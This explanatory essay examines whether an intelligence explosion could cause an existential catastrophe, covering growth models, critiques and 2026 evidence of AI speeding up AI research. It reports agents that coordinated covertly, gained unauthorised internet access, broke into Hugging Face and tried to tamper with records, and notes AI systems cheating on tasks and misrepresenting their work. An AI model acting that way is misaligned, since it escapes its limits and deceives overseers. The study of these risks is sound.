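# Could an intelligence explosion end human civilisation, and what would it mean for there to be no future?

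## What an intelligence explosion and an existential catastrophe are

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems building better AI systems. An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or any other event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. The worry that machines might end human rule is about as old as the computer. In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing thought that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good later coined the phrase "intelligence explosion".

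### Good's argument of 1965

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. It defines this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, human intelligence would fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make. Many quotations omit his condition, included in a Gizmodo article on his life, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

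Everything up to "could design better machines" follows more or less from the definition, but the explosion does not. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good assumed, without saying so, that the design step repeats, with the first AI creating a second, the second creating a third, and so on. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spelled out the reasoning in *The Singularity*. A machine more intelligent than people will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than the best that people can design. People designed the first machine, so that machine can design one more intelligent than itself, and "by similar reasoning" the next machine can do the same.

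Much of the argument depends on those last three words. By definition, the first machine is better than humans at designing machines, but the definition doesn't guarantee that the machine it designs will be a better designer than it is. The argument therefore works only if every increase in intelligence brings a matching increase in the ability to design intelligence. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, and he grants that denying it may be the most promising way to resist the argument.

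An endless line of machines, each designing a better one, need not produce an intelligence explosion. Suppose the second machine is 10% more capable than the first, the third is 5% more capable than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. The improvements never stop, but no machine ever becomes even 22% more capable than the first. For similar reasons, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In their economic models, it may not follow if new ideas get harder to find or if another input, such as computing power, limits progress.

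Good had been less sure three years earlier. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers who build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, work up to a baby and then to a baby Newton, teach the machine how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", although he thought it "odds on" that it did not. He also thought a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

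### Surpassing, improving, accelerating

The most useful current definition of an intelligence explosion is a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. It comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper, as did staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. The paper focuses mainly on software-driven explosions, which come from better algorithms, data and code and need no additional chips. In these, AI systems take over more and more of AI research, which in effect enlarges the research workforce. That workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

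Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that defining the event precisely is "tricky". Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter, mathematical definition, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time, but Ord is not sure that anyone in the field literally expects this. The looser sense is enough for questions of danger, because a government that has to absorb ten years of progress in ten months faces the same problems whether or not capabilities would, in theory, have reached infinity.

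People in this debate often confuse three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that machines surpass humans, that machines improve machines, and that progress accelerates.

Decades of ordinary work by human researchers might produce machines that surpass human ability without any intelligence explosion. The careful version of the argument in Chalmers's paper is compatible with this. He claims that human-level AI will arrive "before long" (within centuries), that AI beyond any human will follow within decades, and far more intelligent AI within further decades. These claims hold only "absent defeaters", his term for whatever stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent beings, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. An argument on that timetable supports the arrival of very intelligent machines but does not show that years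 of progress will shrink to months.

AI already helps to build AI. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, but the "self" is misleading because no single program has to rewrite its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from human-level to superhuman AI, uses "self" in a purely structural sense and applies the term to any process in which AI aids the research that produces the next AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the loop can run through a whole arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, and that a growing AI share of the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process. Better computer chips have long powered the tools engineers use to design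 the next chips, and people don't call that an intelligence explosion.

The third claim is acceleration, which can have ordinary causes, such as more money and more researchers. An explosion needs what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, where AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. Chan and colleagues regard this as necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion as they define it.

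Progress can also accelerate because machines get faster without getting cleverer, which Chalmers calls a "speed explosion" and distinguishes from an intelligence explosion. If the machines doing the design work double their own speed after every two years of working time, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop this well before then, but perhaps only at speeds far beyond those of the human brain.

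### Superintelligence, misalignment and loss of control

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Chalmers defines it as a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In his argument, he judges intelligence only by behaviour, so a superintelligence need not be conscious. Some philosophers doubt that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured and compared across systems as different as humans and machines. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) finds these doubts reasonable but sets them aside because he thinks the case for an intelligence explosion fails even without them.

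A misaligned AI system is one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives an example that later writers have varied many times. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the whole solar system into computing equipment to find the answer, killing the person who asked. The Singularity Institute, a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the danger comes from indifference, because human survival takes scarce resources that an AI might use for something else.

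Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It differs from misalignment, since people can retrain or switch off a misaligned system as long as they hold the controls. A recent incident falls between the two. As Chan and colleagues recount, OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, supposedly in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. They had escaped their restrictions, but investigators could still reconstruct the episode, and the people in charge could still act on what they learned. Chan and colleagues fear that more capable systems could keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that nobody can shut down.

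### What makes a catastrophe existential

Bostrom's definition classifies risks by their scope and intensity. Scope is how many people a risk threatens, whether one person, a group, or all of humanity. Intensity is "endurable" if the victims can recover or cope, and "terminal" if the risk would annihilate them or irreversibly cripple their prospects. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom wrote that its adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he revised the definition to require that the extinction be premature and to specify that the potential is for *desirable* development. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

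Under these definitions, the number of deaths does not determine whether a catastrophe is existential. A pandemic that killed four billion people would be the worst event in recorded history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt over three centuries and carried on. Suppose instead that AI systems took control of every government, army and company without killing anybody, kept people fed and entertained, and never gave control back. Humanity would never again decide anything important about its own future, and if it thereby lost most of what that future could have held, the catastrophe would be existential. Bostrom gives the example of a Nazi-style Reich, which would count as endurable if it lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover, but not if nobody could ever bring it down.

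Some readers find this classification repellent. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's scheme excludes genocide from the gravest class by definition, since genocide destroys one people but the species survives. Bostrom had anticipated some of this objection, writing that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or minor, and that a decade-long Reich could be terminal for the groups it persecuted. The objection seems fair as a complaint about the word "endurable", but it is weaker against the concept of existential catastrophe, which covers losses from which humanity cannot recover and leaves open how much anyone should care about other losses.

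A harder difficulty is that "potential" depends on a value judgement. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential disasters includes a world in which human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity", and someone who is content with human life roughly as it is may not consider that a disaster. He also noted that counting extinction as a disaster assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves finds it "not completely clear" what the notion means. One of the choices she discusses is whether to define the catastrophe as a loss of potential or as a loss of expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event that makes a good future very unlikely but still possible destroys a great deal of expected value but arguably leaves the potential intact.

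A *risk* of catastrophe depends on what people know. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because people at the time could not be sure.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument that an intelligence explosion could end human civilisation, and that this would be a loss of a special kind, has five premises:

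1. An intelligence explosion can happen.
2. Humans could lose control of AI systems during it.
3. That loss of control could lead to human extinction, or to disempowerment: people might survive and yet lose the ability to decide their own future.
4. Nobody could undo the result.
5. The result would be bad beyond the harm it did to the people alive at the time.

The first four premises are mainly factual claims about how AI research responds to more effort, how machines behave, and whether a defeated humanity could recover. Evidence can count for or against them, though for some there is little so far. Premise 5 is an ethical claim, which no measurement of AI progress will settle. The distinction is not quite exact, since people may disagree about whether someone who lives well under a benevolent machine government has been harmed.

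One can deny any of the five and keep the rest. Thorstad denies the first. He argues that an explosion requires growth that *stays* rapid while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude, and that initially fast growth often slows. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model published in 1960 projected that it would reach infinity by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion.

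Someone else might accept premise 1 but doubt premise 2, for reasons that Chan and colleagues themselves mention. AI could also speed up safety research, and systems may become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before they are superhuman in general, which would leave society more time. A critic of premise 3 could object that machines nobody controls might still leave people alone, and a critic of premise 4 that the rule of machines might break down, as human empires have. A critic of premise 5 can agree that the deaths of eight billion people would be an immense evil, but hold that there would be no further loss beyond those deaths and the suffering around them.

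Each of the factual premises builds on the ones before it, so doubts compound. If someone restates the first four as predictions and gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. But refuting premise 1 would not make AI safe, because humans could also lose control of systems that had improved slowly.

*The singularity overview and framework* (2012), a blog post that divides the same debate into an "Explosion thesis", an "Unfriendliness thesis" and a third thesis, warns that splitting an argument up like this can hide connections between its parts. The connection between premises 1 and 2 is important because a faster explosion leaves less time to notice that a system is misaligned and do something about it. Evidence for an especially fast explosion is therefore also evidence that loss of control is more likely.

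## When self-improvement would accelerate and when it would fade

Better AI systems speed up AI research, but each discovery makes further discoveries harder. Premise 1, that an intelligence explosion can happen, holds only if the speedup can outweigh the growing difficulty for long enough to matter. Simple growth equations show the conditions under which it would.

### Three kinds of growth

Let A be the capability of an AI system on some numerical scale. The simplest model of self-improvement assumes that the speed at which A grows depends only on A:

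dA/dt = kA^p

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A changes, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent. If p equals 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. Growth is then exponential, like savings growing at a fixed interest rate, and every doubling takes as long as the last. If p is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed of improvement. A keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls and each doubling takes longer than the last.

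If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Mathematically, A reaches infinity on a particular date. Mathematicians call this a singularity.

Suppose A starts at 1 and would triple in a year if its starting growth rate held steady. Then k is the natural logarithm of 3 (about 1.1), and for any p above 1, A reaches infinity in 1/((p − 1) × ln 3) years. That is about 1.8 years if p is 1.5 and about 4.6 years if p is 1.2.

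| Growth exponent p | A after 1 year | A after 1.8 years | A after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.2 | 81 |
| 1.2 | 3.5 | 12 | about 38,000 |
| 1.5 | 4.9 | about 7,900 | past the singularity |

After one year, someone with noisy data could easily mistake the third row for the second. After four years, A is more than 400 times larger in the third row than in the second. Ord warns that very fine differences near the borderline determine how all these models behave, while measurements of AI capability are rough.

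Infinity here marks the point where the equation stops describing anything real. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a paper by Chan and colleagues on the timing of such explosions, also treats it that way, not as a prediction. The equation can still describe the years before that point well.

### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent p depends on two features of research that economists have studied for decades. Ord takes them from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

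dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. Two hundred researchers achieve less than twice as much as one hundred, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta), which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find as A rises, so growth in A slows down if L stays fixed.

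Automation changes this because better software supplies more labour. Let A measure how efficiently AI software turns computing power into research, and let C be the amount of computing power. If AI does all the research, L equals C × A, so doubling A doubles the workforce. Substituting C × A for L multiplies the right-hand side by A^λ, which makes the total exponent on A p = 1 + λ − β. With a fixed stock of chips, progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β.

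Much of the debate uses a different number, the returns to research effort, or r. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines r as the number of times AI software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. In its toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress fades because each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last but only doubles the number of researchers.

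If each doubling instead requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many would occur within eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The value of r is about 0.6 in the first version, where progress fizzles, and about 1.7 in the second, where it explodes.

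In the economists' notation, r is λ divided by β. It is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which is also when p is above 1, so the two numbers share a threshold. They differ everywhere else. Both follow from the same two quantities, and the link between them is p = 1 + β(r − 1). If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is still 1.2, but p is only 1.05, and the time to infinity in the tripling example goes from about 9 years to about 18. A value of r above 1 therefore means that progress would accelerate after full automation, but it does not give the date. (Ord's paper uses the letter r for the exponent p, so the two are easy to mix up.)

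The weakness in this derivation is that more efficient software means more copies of the same AI researcher, not necessarily a more intelligent one. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Tadepalli (2026) is more critical in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that enough weak researchers can't always replace a strong one. Otherwise, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

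Tadepalli's model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research each chip produces on those tasks. An explosion needs a return above 1 on both. If only the output per chip improves, the tasks that still need humans increasingly limit progress. If AI only learns new tasks, the same chips have to be divided among more and more work. With recent data, 49% of simulated runs led to an explosion. However, the model covers only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

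### Why a singularity needs ever-shorter generations

All these equations treat AI progress as continuous, but developers have to finish a better system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time from one system to the next the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

If a new system arrived every six months with the square of its predecessor's capability, capability would rise from 10 to 100 after six months, 10,000 after a year and ten thousand trillion after two years. This is much faster than exponential growth, and the doubling time would shrink towards zero. Yet capability would be finite on every date, because only a limited number of generations could come before it. A loop with a fixed generation time therefore cannot produce a singularity, however large the gains.

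Ord's theorem gives two conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The lengths of all the generations must add up to a finite total, and their gains must add up to an infinite one. The gains need not grow, since adding the same amount each time is enough if the generations shorten fast enough.

A singularity does not necessarily occur even if the time each generation takes shrinks towards zero. Suppose the first generation takes two years and the machines of the nth generation work n times as fast as the first. The generations take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and these times add up to infinity, so no singularity occurs. If the nth generation instead works n² times as fast, all the generations together take only about 3.3 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed this difference between linear and quadratic speed-ups in his models of 1999 and 2003.

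The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a simple model of this kind in 1985. In this speed explosion, like the one Chalmers describes, AI takes over the work behind Moore's Law, the doubling of computer speeds every two years. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last (24 months, 12, 6, 3 and so on), so speed approaches infinity at 48 months.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and install the new machines. The first five doublings are unchanged and finish after 46.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but it now takes a month, as does every later doubling. At 48 months, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are about 262,000 times as fast. The one-month minimum removes the singularity, but computers still become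 4,096 times as fast every year.

Ord thinks such a floor is likely. Some improvements, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a model, take seconds, but they account for little of what makes AI better at research. Designing a better training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Progress would start as exponential growth at the pace of human researchers, then accelerate while automation shortens the generations. Once the generations cannot get any shorter, progress would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as AI approaches some ceiling.

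Even in a smooth model, growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. If each AI researcher's contribution rises slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of other researchers, capability can grow faster than any exponential and still be finite at all times. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom people often associate with "the singularity", preferred an equation of this type because he found infinite knowledge in a finite world hard to explain.

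The danger to humans does not depend on a singularity either. Ord thinks that a tenfold speed-up of AI research, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring many of the dangers. In the two years a government might need to pass and enforce a law, AI would advance as much as it would in twenty years at the current pace.

Self-improvement can be fast even while it is fading. Forethought works out a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in ten months although progress is slowing throughout. With an r of 3, the four doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. A regulator would much prefer the first case, but might not keep up in either. What matters is how fast AI improves compared with how fast people can notice a problem and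 respond to it.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

The discussion so far has mostly treated chips as fixed, but AI could also help make more and better chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops and measures the room for growth in "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for software quality.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for growth |
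|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research and engineering | Training a new model (about three months) | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | Fitting new technology into factories and printing chips (many months) | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Mining, building and running factories | Building new factories (years) | About 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

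The percentages are rough judgements and assume that neither regulation nor war interferes. They rise down the table because, if robots can build everything that goes into making robots, twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones. Any improvement in their design then pushes the return above 1. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three.

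An intelligence explosion could happen even if progress from software improvements alone slowed down. Forethought describes a gradual version that starts at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024, speeds up as robots take over chip production, and eventually doubles AI capacity in months or less. People would have much more warning than in a software-driven explosion, and many more companies and countries would have to take part.

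Estimates of how far AI could improve are even less certain. For software, Forethought supposes that training the first AI at the level of the best humans takes about 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in learning, and that better algorithms could close that gap. It then guesses that a further ten-millionfold improvement beyond the brain is possible. Ord lists several lower points at which progress might stop, including the limits of neural networks, silicon chips and the available training data. On some subjects, the data may lack the information a system would need. An explosion might stop well short of the nearly perfect reasoner that many discussions assume.

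### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have taken on a heavy burden of proof and have not met it, though he does not claim that such an explosion is physically impossible. The growth rates they need are extraordinary, so they must do more than show that such growth is possible or that nothing rules it out. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for example, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite in month 18.

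Thorstad adds that ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to count as an explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. But with one doubling a month, as in Solomonoff's model with a floor, exponential growth gives a thousandfold increase in ten months. Those who predict an intelligence explosion still bear the burden of proof, but they only need to show that progress will become very fast and stay fast for a while, which is a weaker claim than that growth will be hyperbolic (the kind that p above 1 produces).

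Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Thorstad cites a review by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so Moore's Law continued only because of enormous increases in labour and capital.

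The growth equations already include this effect as β, and an explosion requires only that λ be larger. The chip figures can even support the case for an explosion. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Keeping that pace while productivity fell eighteenfold took about eighteen times as much research effort, which is a little over four doublings. Twenty-one doublings of output from four of input is a return of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Forethought also reports about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of hardware research. That figure covers all research inputs, including equipment, and Forethought expects a lower return on thinking alone.

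So diminishing returns do not by themselves refute premise 1. Thorstad makes a better point, that growth has to *stay* fast. Many forecasters expect Moore's Law to end this decade, and most of the others think it already has. Forethought accepts that r must fall to zero at the physical limits, but sees no good reason for those limits to lie just above human level. It argues that humans are probably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and that nothing suggests they are the cleverest possible. This is a decent argument that there is room for AI to improve beyond human level, but it gives much less reason to think that r stays above 1 while AI uses up that room.

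Other critics worry that computing power is a bottleneck. AI software improved in years when computing power was also growing quickly, so the extra chips may have caused much of the improvement, and progress might stall if the number of chips stopped growing. Forethought replies that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can substitute for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Forethought still cuts its estimate of r roughly in half to allow for this bottleneck.

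Training time is another possible bottleneck, because a new model can take months to train. Forethought suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. A thirtyfold gain, for instance, could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for building a larger model. Forethought therefore thinks training time would delay an explosion more than prevent it. Ord's theorem shows that this approach yields a singularity only if training times can shrink towards zero, and he expects there to be a minimum training time. A minimum of one week would still allow some very fast progress.

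### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Chalmers

Much of this continues an argument that began in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They disagreed about what an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself, and whether those gains would compound or diminish. Neither persuaded the other. Their book of the debate includes Hanson's closing essay "What Core Argument?", a record of their live debate in 2011, and his later piece "Foom Debate, Again" ("foom" is slang for a very sudden intelligence explosion).

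In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the disagreement testable. Both sides cited the evolution of human ancestors, Moore's Law and the history of chess programs, and each could explain the evidence in its own terms. He proposed that everyone write down a curve showing the return they expect on each further investment in intelligence, and say which past observations would have proved other curves wrong. Calculating r from the history of a technology, as in the chip example above, is one way to do this.

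Chess shows why the evidence did not settle whether progress would accelerate. Programs have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo points, the usual rating scale, which suggests no acceleration. But Ord notes that Elo is logarithmic, and the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Some measures can even reach infinity. A system that fails once in a hundred tasks goes a hundred tasks between failures on average, and that number becomes infinite if the system never fails, even if it is perfect at only one kind of task.

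Thorstad also asks what "intelligence" means in the claim that machine intelligence has grown by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, and whether growth in that quantity would give machines the powers that people fear. His opponents can avoid part of the problem by talking about research output instead of intelligence, as the economists do, but they would then need to argue that more research output leads to dangerous systems.

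Chalmers's defence rests on a weaker assumption than Bostrom's model. His proportionality thesis, that design ability keeps pace with intelligence, does not require the percentage gain to grow from one generation to the next. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, a thousandfold increase takes about 73 generations. That is 73 years if a generation takes a year, and about six years if it takes a month. The slower pace would fit his prediction of far more intelligent AI within decades, and the faster one would look like an explosion to people living through it.

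Thorstad concludes that neither Chalmers's defence nor Bostrom's gives enough support to its assumptions about growth. This seems right about Chalmers. The proportionality thesis is a claim about how hard the next improvement will be, and reflection on the concept of intelligence cannot establish it. But the hypothesis Thorstad attacks is stronger than premise 1. It requires growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, whereas a few doublings could shrink years of AI progress to months before growth stopped.

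Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because slow growth at one stage can give way to faster growth later. Measurements can still show whether AI research is speeding up now, and by how much.

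## What the evidence says about AI automating AI research

By late 2026, AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company, perhaps to twice its earlier pace. It is much less clear that this speed-up could compound into an intelligence explosion.

### How much of the research AI does

Most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that by November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic also grades its research work by how much of it AI does. In August, Claude "led" 26% of that work, up from under 1% in February, meaning that it did most of a task from a general request while people supervised, corrected its course and approved the result. On over 90% of the work, Claude at least does large chunks under close direction.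 Anthropic says Claude does not work fully autonomously on any of the research it measured. OpenAI reports that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour.

These numbers measure the amount of work done rather than the progress it produces. They could all rise if AI agents wrote ten times as much code as before, even if most of it made no difference to the next model. Pistillo and colleagues point out that some measures are also close to their maximum. A share of code that already exceeds 90% can barely grow, even if the systems become much better. Each company also chooses what to measure and publish.

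AI's record as a researcher is mixed. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference (workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference). AI systems have also beaten human experts on an AI safety research problem. Yet GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Current systems also sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they did, so people have to spend time checking their work.

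### Whether progress has become faster

The best outside evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. From mid-August to late October 2026, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main conclusion, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

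One measure of Anthropic's progress is its index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single number. Since October 2025, the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. Outsiders cannot see part of this acceleration, because METR also counted models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

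METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the faster rise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, 80% of the increase means that AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace.

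The estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and a model can get better at those faster than at open-ended research.

Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. His defence is reasonable,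 but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within its team. METR does not seem to have sought a dramatic result, since thezvi writes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration.

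Anthropic's employees give a much higher number. In informal polls and interviews, those who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, research labour increased roughly twelvefold but the pace of research only doubled, so some other input must be limiting progress. The simpler explanation is that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, partly for its sample size and framing, and partly because METR's own research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

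How we interpret these numbers also matters for safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, defines a level of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In its public August report, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

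METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 2 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it might soon meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it already has, based on her reading of the assessment and the policy.

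Even a true doubling in the pace of progress would fall far short of an intelligence explosion, because ten years of progress would still take five years rather than ten months. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but did not show that progress would have accelerated without any growth in compute. Its finding therefore doesn't establish that the acceleration can sustain itself without extra computing power or human labour. Chan and colleagues, relying on work by Cunningham and colleagues, judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

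### Diminishing returns

AI research could accelerate by itself only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1 after full automation. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. These suggest acceleration, but the uncertainty is very large, with 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1 in one subfield, 0.4 to 2.7 in another and 1.1 to 3.2 in the third. In the first two subfields, the data are therefore also compatible with progress that fades.

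Chan and colleagues illustrate what such values would mean by averaging the estimates across the subfields, which gives a λ of 1.40 (how strongly progress responds to more research labour) and a β of 1.01 (how quickly ideas get harder to find). With these values, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about as long as software improvements now take to double training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

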